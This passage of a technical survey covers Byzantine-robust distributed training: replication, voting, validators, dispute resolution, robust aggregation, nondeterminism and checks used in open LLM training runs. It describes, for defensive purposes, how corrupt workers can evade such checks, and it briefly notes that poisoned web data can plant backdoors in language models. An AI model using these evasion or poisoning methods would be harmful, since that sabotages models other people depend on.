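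*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) shows that the server can recover the result of each computation, not just their sum, at least when the workers report every gradient separately. The server rejects any value reported by fewer than u workers, then computes disputed results itself, starting with the most disputed. This never takes more than s/u local computations, rounded down, and a cyclic assignment can take fewer.

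The reason is that the attack with separate teams needs several gradients that all the liars have in common. To force k local computations, the adversary needs k gradients that the same uk workers all compute. With as many gradients as workers, k neighbouring gradients have s + u − k + 1 workers in common, so

uk ≤ s + u − k + 1, which gives k ≤ (s + u + 1)/(u + 1)

For five corrupt workers and six copies, k is at most 3, so the server computes at most three gradients instead of five. This advantage disappears when there are many more gradients than workers; with three times as many gradients as workers, the limit is five again. Sending every gradient separately also multiplies the traffic, as in ByzShield and Aspis, though Rajesh and colleagues describe a second version that sends less without more local computations.

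### Random validators instead of a server

Random checks don't need a trusted server. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for volunteers who train a model together without trusting each other. They can all access the training data. Each volunteer combines one slice of everyone's gradients, using centred clipping instead of averaging.

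The checks work like this:

1. Before the workers combine their gradients, each one publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient does.
2. After the step, the workers jointly draw random numbers, which no minority can predict or control. These numbers select a few validators and a worker for each validator to check.
3. Each validator recomputes the gradient of the worker it is checking, instead of computing a new gradient for the next step.
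4. If the result doesn't match the hash, the validator accuses that worker. Everyone then recomputes the gradient, and bans the accused worker if the accusation is true or the validator if it is false.

The penalty for false accusations matters because validators may be corrupt too. Corrupt workers could also cheat when they combine a slice, so the other workers test the result with a random projection, much as DRACO's server does to find corrupt messages under the cyclic code.

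Some offences leave no proof, such as refusing to send data to one other worker. In such cases, any worker can have another removed but must leave too. An honest worker will only do this to a corrupt one, so each use of the rule removes at least one corrupt worker and at most one honest one. If seven of 16 workers are corrupt, removing one of each leaves six of 14, a slightly smaller share.

Unlike Gupta and Vaidya's random checks, this design also uses clipping to limit the damage a false gradient can do in one step. The checks limit how many steps a corrupt worker remains in training. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that, when the target accuracy is high enough, training needs about as many steps as it would without corrupt workers. The proof assumes that fewer than half the workers are corrupt and that the corrupt set doesn't change.

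In a test of the system, 16 workers, seven of them corrupt, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The corrupt workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until they were banned. Banning all seven usually took fewer than 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. Training with the coordinate-wise median failed to converge even without an attack.

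Two validators use an eighth of the computing power, so the redundancy ratio is only about 1.14, whereas exact recovery with seven corrupt workers would need 15 copies of every gradient. However, the validators provide a much weaker guarantee, because the model's accuracy can drop sharply before the system bans the attackers.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven corrupt workers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it would have by restarting training from scratch. They did not test the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which had been the hardest to resist on images, because it was difficult to run efficiently across real machines.

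An open system also has to stop one attacker from joining under many names. New workers must compute gradients correctly for many consecutive steps before their results count. An attacker can still create many identities, but needs computing power for each one.

### Disputes over a whole training run

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of search to settle disputes about an entire training run. A client pays two or more companies to train the same model but doesn't trust any of them. Each company runs the whole training program, so the redundancy is between complete runs rather than between workers in one run. If the final models differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong.

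Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each company has saved 20 checkpoints, copies of the training state at regular intervals. The referee proceeds as follows:

1. It compares hashes of the checkpoints and finds the first interval of 400 steps in which the two runs diverge.
2. Both companies repeat those 400 steps and save 20 checkpoints within them. This narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and one more round narrows it to a single step.
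3. Both companies repeat that step and send a hash for every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation that has the same inputs in both runs but different outputs.
4. The referee carries out that one operation and rejects the company whose output is wrong.

The companies repeat 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints per round they would repeat only about 1%, but the checkpoints for a model with eight billion parameters would need a few terabytes of storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes. A company can't change what it claims to have computed between rounds, because the hash of each step depends on the hashes of all the operations in it.

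Hofmeister and colleagues' server has to compute a full gradient for at least one example, which may be too much for a small machine if the model is large. Verde's referee performs only one operation, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

The client gets the correct model if at least one company is honest. If all of them are corrupt, the referee still picks one of the false results. Protection against s corrupt companies therefore takes s + 1 complete runs, which is at least twice the computation of a single run. Arun and colleagues report that the available alternative, a cryptographic proof of correct training, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

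### Replaying suspicious steps

Google uses recomputation on its own machines, where the concern is faulty hardware rather than sabotage. *Gemini* (2023) describes replaying computations to find defective chips, which works because the training system is deterministic, so a healthy chip gives the same result every time. In earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many training steps that might have been corrupt.

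*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method. When the training metrics for a step look suspicious, the system immediately repeats that step and compares checksums from the individual devices to find the source of any error. During the training run, the system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall, revealed real hardware corruption.

Only 0.25% of steps are replayed, so although most replays are false alarms, they add far less computation than the 200% added by three copies of every gradient. The approach is attractive because faults are rare. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that silent data corruption caused only 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Llama 3.

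*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a similar method. The method compares a measurement of each step with its average during early training, and repeats the step if the difference suggests a harmful update. The workers can make this comparison after combining their gradients, so that they all reach the same decision. If each worker decided separately, a large cluster could have frequent false alarms.

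Small errors, like most of those that Ma and colleagues measured, may not show up in the metrics, so both methods can miss them. The number of confirmed faults in Gemini 2.5 is therefore a minimum.

Replaying suspicious steps would offer little protection against an adversary. Corrupt workers could keep their gradients within the normal range, as in the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and never trigger a replay. If they did trigger one, they could send the same false gradient again. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid both problems by randomly choosing which workers to check and having a different worker redo the computation.

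## Redundancy that makes honest gradients more alike

Voting, decoding and recomputation all use extra copies of a gradient to find wrong answers. Redundant computation can also help a server that never compares copies. If each worker computes the gradients of several data subsets and sends only their average, the averages from honest workers differ less from one another. Corrupt workers then have less spread to exploit when the server takes a median or trimmed mean.

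### Four unlike subsets

Suppose four workers train on four subsets of the data, whose gradients are 2, 3, 7 and 1, so the correct average is 3.25. The subsets are arranged in a circle, and each worker averages the gradients of one, two or all four neighbouring subsets. Worker 4 is corrupt.

| Subsets per worker | Correct messages of workers 1 to 4 | Variance | Median, whatever worker 4 sends |
|---|---|---|---|
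| 1 | 2, 3, 7, 1 | 5.19 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 2 | 2.5, 5, 4, 1.5 | 1.81 | 3.25 to 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.25, 3.25, 3.25, 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |

When each worker processes one subset, worker 4 can push the median up to 1.75 away from the correct average. With two subsets each, the maximum error falls to 1.25. With all four, every honest worker sends the exact average, but each must do the entire computation.

In general, let there be as many subsets as workers, and let each worker average r subsets chosen at random. Each gradient then has r copies on average, so r is again the redundancy ratio. The expected squared distance between an honest message and the correct average is

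(P − r) / (r(P − 1)) × G²

where G² is the average squared distance between the subsets' gradients and their mean. For small r, this is roughly G²/r.

Averaging also reduces the median's bias. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of gradients that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If any odd number of workers each send one gradient, the median is +1 or −1, although the true mean is 0. If each worker instead averages ten such gradients, most of the averages are near 0, and so is their median.

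### LAD

Li, Allouah and colleagues built a training method called LAD on this idea in March 2026. Before training, the server divides the data into P subsets and gives every worker a copy of all of them. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The server arranges the subsets in a circle in a new random order.
2. It gives each worker a random starting point, a different one for each.
3. Each worker computes the gradients of r consecutive subsets and sends their plain average.
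4. The server combines the messages with any κ-robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, and updates the model.

The assignment is the same as in DRACO's cyclic code, but without the special weights or decoding. The random order gives every subset the same chance of being assigned to corrupt workers, so the mean of the honest messages is correct on average over many steps. This also works if different workers are corrupt at each step, as long as the attacker must choose them before the order is drawn.

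For large clusters and a small learning rate, the convergence theorem limits the average squared gradient that remains after a long run to the order of

G² × √( κ × P(P − r) / (r × s(P − s)) )

The table shows how the spread and this bound fall for 100 workers, relative to their values at r = 1:

| Subsets per worker (r) | Variance of honest messages | Bound on the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
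| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 57% |
| 10 | 9% | 30% |
| 20 | 4% | 20% |
| 41 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

LAD's bound is probably too pessimistic. A κ-robust rule without redundancy has a remaining error of order κG². For 100 workers, 35 of them corrupt, and κ = 1.5, Li, Allouah and colleagues calculate that LAD's bound falls below this only once r reaches 3, though the theorem's own condition requires r = 4 in this example. But at r = 1, LAD is the ordinary method with the subsets reshuffled at every step, so its error shouldn't be larger. The pessimism comes from the value chosen for a free constant in the proof. A different value gives a bound of order κG²/r for small r, which falls as fast as the variance does.

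Li, Allouah and colleagues prove that the cyclic assignment minimises the expected gap between the honest workers' average and the correct one, among all assignments with r subsets per worker. But their proof uses only the fact that every subset has the same number of copies. Groups of workers with identical tasks would therefore minimise the gap equally well, and would also allow the server to take a vote. The practical advantage of the cyclic assignment is that r doesn't have to divide P.

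### What the LAD experiments compared

The tests used linear regression with 100 parameters and 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt. There were only 100 training examples, so each subset was a single example. The corrupt workers multiplied their messages by −2.

LAD did better than the trimmed mean alone, and its lead grew with r. Adding nearest-neighbour mixing improved both. DRACO, which needs 41 gradients per worker here, had the lowest loss, but LAD's loss was almost as low with 20. In a second test with r = 10, LAD's advantage was larger when the examples came from more varied sources.

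These comparisons use equal numbers of steps but unequal computation, since at r = 20 a LAD worker computes 20 gradients per step and an uncoded worker computes one. The attack was also mild. With 80 honest workers and 20 that send −2 times their gradient, the expected value of even a plain average still points in the right direction, at 40% of its proper length. The trimmed mean had a trimming parameter of 0.1 although 20% of workers were corrupt, so it couldn't drop all the corrupt values if they fell on the same side. An attack that stays within the spread of the honest gradients, like the one from *A Little Is Enough*, would have been a more direct test of a method that shrinks that spread.

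Com-LAD is a version for slow connections, in which workers compress their averages before sending them. In the test, each worker kept 30 randomly chosen entries out of 100, replaced the rest with zeros, and scaled up the kept entries so that the result was correct on average. With 30 corrupt workers and r = 3, Com-LAD beat the same aggregation rules without redundancy. A method that discards messages by their length did slightly better than Com-LAD with the trimmed mean alone, but worse than Com-LAD with the trimmed mean combined with nearest-neighbour mixing.

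Compression, however, makes honest messages differ again. Even if every worker computes every gradient, each keeps different entries, so the error bound no longer reaches zero. Compression also makes the choice of aggregation rule matter more, because when 70% of the values for each parameter are zeros, the coordinate-wise median is almost always zero and the model doesn't learn.

### Coded robust aggregation

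An earlier method by Li, Xiao and Skoglund, from June 2025, needs much less storage. It is based on stochastic gradient coding, which Bitar, Wootters and El Rouayheb designed to handle slow workers (*Stochastic Gradient Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Learning*, 2019). In that scheme, the server gives each data point to a few workers, chosen so that every pair of points has about the same number of workers in common. Each worker divides each point's gradient by the number of copies of that point and sends the sum, and the server adds up whatever arrives in time. For least-squares problems with randomly slow workers, the squared error is eventually inversely proportional to the number of copies, so using two copies instead of one halves it.

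A plain sum offers no protection against a corrupt worker, so Li, Xiao and Skoglund keep the redundant data and the weighted sums but have the server apply a median or another robust rule. They fix the allocation of data subsets to workers before training. Ideally, every pair of workers shares the same number of subsets, but this is often impossible. With 1,000 subsets and 40 per worker, for example, each pair would have to share 1.6 subsets. The experiments therefore used random allocation.

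If each worker holds a share f of the data, the bound on the remaining squared gradient, per subset, is about

√2 C D² (1 − f) / (1 − 2√2 C (1 − f))

Here D² is the largest squared distance between any subset's gradient and the mean, and C measures how far corrupt workers can shift the aggregation rule's output. The error falls as f rises and is zero at f = 1. But the theorem applies only if the denominator is positive. With the paper's values of C for its regression task and 20 of 100 workers corrupt, this requires each worker to hold at least 87% of the data for the geometric median and 96% for the coordinate-wise median. In the experiments, workers held 4% or 10%, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

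In the regression test, each of 100 workers held 40 of the 1,000 examples, so there were four copies of each example. With 20 workers corrupt, coded robust aggregation beat both the robust rules alone and stochastic gradient coding with a plain average. It also beat a baseline in which the server was given the identities of the corrupt workers and averaged the gradients from the rest. That baseline lost a fifth of the data in every step, whereas all four copies of an example are assigned to corrupt workers only about 0.16% of the time. However, the baseline used a quarter of the computation that coded robust aggregation did.

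With ten corrupt workers, the loss was nearly the same as without an attack. Li, Xiao and Skoglund point out that exact recovery with Hofmeister and colleagues' scheme would need at least 110 examples per worker here (s + 1 = 11 copies), and the server may also have to compute some gradients itself. DRACO, in which the server computes no gradients, would need 21 copies, or 210 examples per worker.

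Another experiment used a small network trained on handwritten digits, with the data split into 100 subsets, ten copies of each subset, and 20 corrupt workers. Coded robust aggregation did best, both when the data was shuffled and when each subset contained only one digit. In the single-digit test, the median without redundancy did worse than plain averaging, even under attack.

The assumption that corruption is random matters more here than in LAD. Li, Xiao and Skoglund draw new corrupt workers at random at every step and call this the strongest form of attack, because the server can't learn which workers are corrupt. But each worker keeps the same data throughout training, so an adversary who knew which workers held an example could corrupt all four of them and remove it from training.

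### Compared with exact recovery

These are the main differences for 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt:

| | Exact recovery (DRACO) | LAD | Coded robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of each gradient | 41 | any number; up to 20 tested | any number; 4 and 10 tested |
| Remaining error | none | falls as copies increase | falls as copies increase |
| Corrupt workers tolerated | 20 | fewer than 50 | fewer than 50, depending on the rule |
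| Share of the data each worker stores | 41% with a fixed assignment | 100% | 4% or 10% in the tests |

With DRACO, the number of copies determines how many corrupt workers the server can tolerate, and 20 copies are enough for only nine. With the other two methods, the aggregation rule sets the limit and the copies reduce the error. That limit is one half in theory, but κ rises steeply as the number of corrupt workers approaches it. Ignoring constants, the formula for the trimmed mean gives a κ of about 0.4 with 20 corrupt workers, 6 with 40 and over 600 with 49.

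LAD cannot be used for data that must stay with their owners, because of its storage requirement. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same objection to coded schemes in general. Within a data centre, the server could instead send each worker its subsets at every step, but that would multiply the data traffic by r.

Voting also uses the same copies better than averaging does when they agree exactly. With five of 45 workers corrupt and groups of three, corrupt workers win only about 3% of DETOX's group votes on average, whereas averaging leaves 11% of the messages corrupt.

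### What shuffling achieves without extra work

A server that can give every worker the whole data set can also shuffle it first. Suppose each of the four subsets in the first example contains 100 data points, whose gradients vary around the subset's average with a variance of 10. The variance between the subsets is 5.19, and giving each worker two subsets reduces it to about 1.7 on average. Shuffling all 400 data points into four new subsets reduces it to about 0.11, and each worker still processes only 100 data points.

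The results of Li, Xiao and Skoglund are consistent with this. When all the regression examples followed the same underlying model, training reached a similar, very low loss whatever the number of copies, and more copies only made it faster. More copies lowered the final loss substantially only when the examples followed different models.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) gives the exact condition for finding the best parameters for the honest workers' data when s of the P workers are corrupt. Removing any s workers from any group of P − s must leave the group's best parameters unchanged. This condition nearly holds when the data is shuffled and each worker has a large subset, even if no worker repeats another's computation.

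Shuffling can't help when each subset is a single example, as in the LAD test. The only way to make messages more alike in that case is to average more gradients.

### Larger batches without overlap

Reducing the variance of honest messages doesn't require a planned overlap. If the data are shuffled and each worker processes r times as many examples of its own, the variance falls by a factor of r. LAD's formula also multiplies the variance by (P − r)/(P − 1), which is 0.91 for 100 workers and r = 10, a further reduction of only about 9%.

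Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested larger batches at equal total computation. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers, shuffled data and worker momentum, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Every run went through the data 160 times, so larger batches meant fewer steps. These are the accuracies with the coordinate-wise median:

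| Images per worker and step | Steps, about | None corrupt | 1 of 8 corrupt | 3 of 8 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31,000 | 92.30% | 86.46% | 33.11% |
| 128 | 7,800 | 90.43% | 89.16% | 66.38% |
| 512 | 2,000 | 87.27% | 87.20% | 83.25% |

With three corrupt workers, larger batches raised accuracy by 50 points without redundancy or extra computation. When no worker was corrupt, they lowered accuracy by five points because the model got fewer updates. Yang and colleagues prove that the batch size that minimises their error bound grows with the share of corrupt workers, which matches the table. They also recovered some of the lost accuracy by rescaling every update to the same length. With three corrupt workers, this raised the median's best result to 86.03%. Larger batches also made training faster because the workers communicated less often. In runs with centred clipping and no attack,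 increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images cut training time from 2,007 to 315 seconds.

With shuffled data, overlap makes the trimmed mean less accurate for the same amount of computation. In the earlier comparison with 45 workers, five of them corrupt, the trimmed mean without overlap has a bias of 0.042 standard deviations and a random error of 0.029. If each example instead goes to three workers, as in LAD, each honest message is still an average of 32 examples, so the bias stays at about 0.041. But the step covers only 480 different examples instead of 1,440, so the random error rises to at least 0.046.

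Workers' batches have to overlap only when together they contain more examples than the data set. In the LAD test, which has 100 workers and 100 examples, this happens once each worker processes two examples. One step of training a large model usually covers a tiny fraction of the data, so workers can process larger batches without repeating each other's examples.

Worker momentum has a similar effect. If a worker gets a new random subset at every step, its running average covers several subsets, though it computes only one gradient per step. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, variance reduction, in which workers use earlier gradients to correct the noise in new ones. Byrd-SAGA combines variance reduction with the geometric median, and a later method, Byz-VR-MARINA, has the best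 convergence guarantees the work reports.

Li, Allouah and colleagues left variance reduction out of their compressed tests because a worker that is honest now may have been corrupt earlier, which makes its history misleading. Momentum has the same weakness. If the corrupt workers change from step to step, the server needs messages that are alike within a single step. Larger batches of shuffled data provide such messages without coding.

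## What comparing copies requires in practice

A majority vote requires honest copies of a gradient to match to the last bit, and on real machines they often don't. It also requires several workers to have the same data. A median has neither requirement, but majority vote and median both depend on an honest server and a limit on the number of corrupt workers. LAD and coded robust aggregation never compare copies, so small differences between honest answers don't matter.

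### Why honest copies differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in a 32-bit format and round the result to 16 bits. One order gives 23.375 and another gives 23.390625.

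Computing a gradient takes billions of additions, which a graphics card splits among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of card have different numbers of processing units, so the software divides the work differently on each. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of Nvidia card, with the same software, the same random seed and deterministic settings, but the results diverged.

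Matching results are much easier to get from identical machines. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* reports tests of inference, the running of a finished model, in dozens of set-ups. With fixed settings, the results were nearly always identical to the last bit, and the differences between set-ups were consistent rather than random. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes Psyche, a network for training models over the internet, warns, however, that even two accelerators of the same kind may give different products for the same matrices. Inference is simpler than training, but deterministic training is also possible on uniform hardware, since Google relies on it to replay suspicious steps. Mismatches are most serious in clusters of mixed machines, such as those that volunteers contribute.

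Some differences between copies come from deliberate randomness. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and data augmentation alters training images at random. Rajput and colleagues trained with random crops and flips, so a vote works only if all the workers in a group crop and flip each image in the same way. The server can easily arrange this by sending each group a random seed, a starting number from which all its workers generate the same random choices.

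Tiny differences between honest workers' results can let corrupt workers win a vote. Suppose five workers compute a gradient whose true value is 12. Three honest workers with different graphics cards return 11.999, 12.000 and 12.001, while two corrupt workers both send −24. No value has a majority, so DETOX would use zero. ByzShield's software would pick the most frequent value, −24. The median of the five values is 11.999, only 0.001 below the true value. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy avoided the problem in their tests by ensuring that honest workers returned identical gradients.

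### Making copies match

Arun and colleagues built a software library called RepOps (short for "reproducible operators"), which performs additions in the same order on every graphics card. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, which is harmless, but adds up the products within each entry in a fixed order. This leaves some of the card's processing units idle. The extra time compared with ordinary software was:

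| Model | Task | Graphics card | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT | training | A100 | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | training | A100 | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | fine-tuning | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

This slowdown applies to every copy. At the best training figure in the table, three reproducible copies take about five times as much computing time as one ordinary gradient, and eleven copies take about 18 times as much. The comparison also favours RepOps because both sides used 32-bit numbers, and RepOps doesn't yet support the 16-bit formats that developers commonly use to save time and memory. It also works only when each copy of the program runs on a single card, and Arun and colleagues leave larger set-ups to future work.

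Srivastava and colleagues have each machine calculate with more digits than it needs and then round, which usually removes the differences. Rounding fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If one card gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The first machine therefore records which way it rounded in the doubtful cases, and the second rounds the same way. With this method, training runs of ResNet-50 and a small version of GPT-2 matched exactly across three types of card.

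Arun and colleagues report that training GPT-2 with that method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal and produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. That is less overhead than RepOps adds, but the method is for an auditor who repeats someone else's training afterwards. In a group vote, one worker would have to go first, and the others would need its records before they could finish.

The simplest remedy is to give every worker the same card and software, but the copies may then have the same faults. A bug in a shared library makes every honest worker return the same wrong gradient, which then wins the vote. Arun and colleagues raise a related concern about companies that appear independent but rent machines in the same data centre.

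Reproducible arithmetic isn't enough if workers carry over information from earlier steps. In the *Covenant-72B* run, participants compressed their updates heavily, and each kept a record of what the compression had left out to add to its next update. Two participants with the same data but different records would send different updates. To compare these updates, the server would have to keep the records identical too, so the same participants would need to work as a group from the start.

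### What a tolerance lets through

The server can accept two copies as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance, instead of requiring an exact match. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy similarly suggest sorting the returned gradients into clusters and holding a vote among the clusters.

Suppose the true gradient is 12, honest copies differ from it by up to 0.01, and the server allows a difference of 0.05 between copies to avoid false alarms. The server requests the gradient from two workers, as in a scheme that only detects errors with s = 1. The honest worker sends 12.00 and the corrupt one sends 12.05. The difference is within the allowed limit, so the server averages the two values and gets 12.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error moves the parameter by only 0.0025. But the corrupt worker can repeat this at every step, and after 1,000 steps the errors add up to 2.5 if nothing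 pulls the parameter back, whereas honest rounding errors would mostly have cancelled.

This is the same weakness that lets attackers bias a median while staying within the normal spread of honest gradients. It is much milder here because the tolerance only has to cover rounding differences between copies of one gradient, whereas gradients from different training examples ranged from 1 to 7 in the six-worker example.

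Small errors can still add up across parameters. If the server allows an error of 0.001 in each of a million parameters, a corrupt worker can add a vector of length 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 to the gradient. Late in training, when the true gradient is short, this could be enough to reverse the update.

With 2s + 1 copies, the server can avoid setting a tolerance by taking the coordinate-wise median of the copies. If two honest workers send 12.00 and 12.01, the median of three values lies between those two, whatever the third worker sends, so the error is no larger than the rounding difference between honest workers. This doesn't work with only s + 1 copies, since the corrupt workers may be in the majority. Schemes that detect errors first and resolve them later therefore depend much more on exact matches. They also need to identify which workers are corrupt, and a server that expels workers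 over rounding differences will expel honest ones.

There is some evidence that attackers can exploit tolerances in practice. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged "proofs of learning". A checker verifies these proofs by repeating parts of a training run and accepts small differences in the parameters. Psyche's designers plan to compare duplicated work by three measures of similarity, because an attacker could get around any one measure alone. They acknowledge that too loose a limit would give attackers a subtle but steady influence, and that only experiments can show how much.

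### Several workers need the same data

Redundancy conflicts with federated learning, where data stay with their owners. Exact recovery with s = 5 would require ten other participants to receive each person's data. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that DETOX doesn't preserve privacy, because the server must own the data and divide them among the workers. They leave a version for federated learning to future work. ByzShield's server also stores the data set.

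Encrypting or mixing the data doesn't help much. Lagrange coding can hide data from the workers, but only for computations much simpler than the gradient of a deep network. A median or trimmed mean can work with private data because each worker processes only its own data, though the results are worse when the workers' data differ.

Data sharing is less of an obstacle for language models trained on public text. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained on web text that anyone may download, so several participants could have processed the same passages. Comparing copies still requires extra computation and, for methods such as LAD, extra storage.

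### The server must be honest and receive every gradient

Median aggregation usually relies on an honest server as much as voting does, because a corrupt server can ignore the result of either.

The server must also receive each worker's gradient separately. Large clusters usually avoid this by using all-reduce, in which workers pass partial sums to one another until each has the total. This spreads the traffic evenly, but no machine ever has all the individual gradients, so none can compare them or take their median. Collecting them in one place means moving a lot of data when the model is large. One gradient for 72 billion parameters takes up 288 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and 45 of them take up about 13 terabytes. The Covenant-72B run made this manageable by compressing updates more than 146-fold, to just under 2 gigabytes each.

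If copies must match exactly, each worker can first send only a hash of its gradient. The server counts the votes on the hashes in each group and requests the full gradient from one worker on the winning side. With 45 workers in groups of three, it receives 15 full gradients instead of 45. If a gradient doesn't match its hash, the server asks another worker on that side. This method doesn't work if the server allows a tolerance, because two almost identical gradients have different hashes.

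Open training runs often have no central server, but their participants still have to trust someone. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the system of checks that Covenant-72B later used. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Several validators score the participants and must put up money that they lose if they cheat. But in the version the paper describes, the validator with the most money at stake decides which participants' updates count and supplies the model to newcomers. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could split these tasks among validators too.

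### One party posing as many workers

Every guarantee in this field assumes a limit on the number of corrupt workers. In an open system, one person may be able to register as many workers as they like, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

Suppose one attacker registers corrupt workers alongside 40 honest ones. With 11 copies of each gradient, DRACO guarantees exact recovery from up to five corrupt workers, so the attacker defeats the guarantee by registering six. A median keeps the error bounded until the attacker has registered 40. Half the workers are then corrupt, so no other way of combining the messages would help.

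The remedy has to come from outside the aggregation rule. The organisers can admit only people they know, or require substantial work for each identity, as Gorbunov and colleagues do with their trial period for newcomers. Participants in Covenant-72B were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators each, which also makes an extra identity harder to maintain if the validators can tell when someone hasn't done the work.

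Gauntlet adds a financial incentive against splitting hardware among several participants by making rewards proportional to the square of a participant's score (measured from the lowest score). Someone with ten graphics cards could use them all for one participant that scores 10, earning 10² = 100 shares, or split them among ten participants that score 1 each, earning 10 × 1² = 10 shares in total. This should deter splitting by people who want to make money, but someone who wants to sabotage the model may not care about the reward.

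### Correct gradients from corrupted data

Neither defence protects the model from bad training data. Wrong labels pass a vote because every honest copy contains the same error. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the data, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular phrase or pattern appears in its input. If the model is trained on web text, the attacker may only need to publish suitable pages.

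A median can help if the bad examples are concentrated on a few workers, as in the test by Yin and colleagues in which two of 40 workers had wrong labels. But servers often shuffle the data to make honest gradients more alike, which spreads the bad examples over all the workers. Every gradient is then slightly affected and none stands out. The organisers have to check the data before training, since comparing gradients afterwards won't reveal the problem.

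### What open training runs check instead

Gauntlet doesn't recompute gradients. It tests whether each participant's update improves the model:

1. Every participant trains on some data and uploads its update to cloud storage.
2. The validator picks a few participants at random. For each one, it measures the model's loss on a random sample of data before and after applying the update.
3. It repeats the test on data that it had assigned to that participant. Someone who really trained on those data should improve the loss more there than on the random sample.
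4. It combines the results of many rounds into a rating and uses the updates of the highest-rated participants.

The third step exists because participants can see each other's updates and might copy them to earn a reward without doing the work. It depends on giving each participant different data, whereas a vote needs everyone in a group to use the same data. Voting would make copying harder to detect because honest workers in a group are supposed to send the same answer. Workers would have to publish hashes of their results before seeing one another's, as Gorbunov and colleagues require.

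Lidin and colleagues also want participants to improve on the standard procedure, for instance by processing more data than the validator assigned. An exact comparison would reject such an update even if it were better than the others.

In Lidin and colleagues' first open run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator tested the loss for five participants per round but used updates from the top 15, so most of the updates it used had not passed that test in the same round. Checks that needed less computation, such as whether a participant's copy of the model was up to date, covered more participants. The researchers admit that some malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that a single bad update may get through before its sender's rating falls. To limit the damage, they scaled all the updates to the same length before combining them. Backdoors are a particular worry because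 an update that plants one could still lower the loss on ordinary text.

On average, 24.4 participants in Covenant-72B submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them. The rest were not necessarily attackers, because the system never used more than 20 and kept some participants in reserve to replace any who left.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another open system on the same blockchain network. It splits the model between machines, and its validators continually measure how much work each participant contributes and pay in proportion. By contrast, according to *Covenant-72B*, the training runs for Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and Psyche's 40-billion-parameter Consilience admitted only approved participants.

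Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, also rejects full duplication because it would slow training too much. Its proposal, *SENTINEL*, places trusted computers between the parts of a split model. These computers compare what each worker sends with a running average of what all the workers at that stage have sent. *SENTINEL* bans a worker from the run if it deviates too much several times, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. According to the paper, checking random samples wouldn't be enough because some attacks can damage the model within a few steps.

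The method was tested on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, with a quarter of the workers at each stage corrupt. These are some of the results for attacks on the gradients that pass between stages:

| Attack | Corrupt workers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Send 1 for every entry | 100% | 3.82 | 10.63 |
| Flip 1% of the signs at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
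| Noise within the normal range | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |

SENTINEL stopped the attack that would have wrecked the model, but missed the sign flips completely. The paper describes the effect of undetected attacks as limited, and proves that with a fixed threshold they can move the final result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. Still, an increase of 0.17 in the loss isn't trivial, since a model twice as large reached a loss only about 0.1 lower in the same series of tests.

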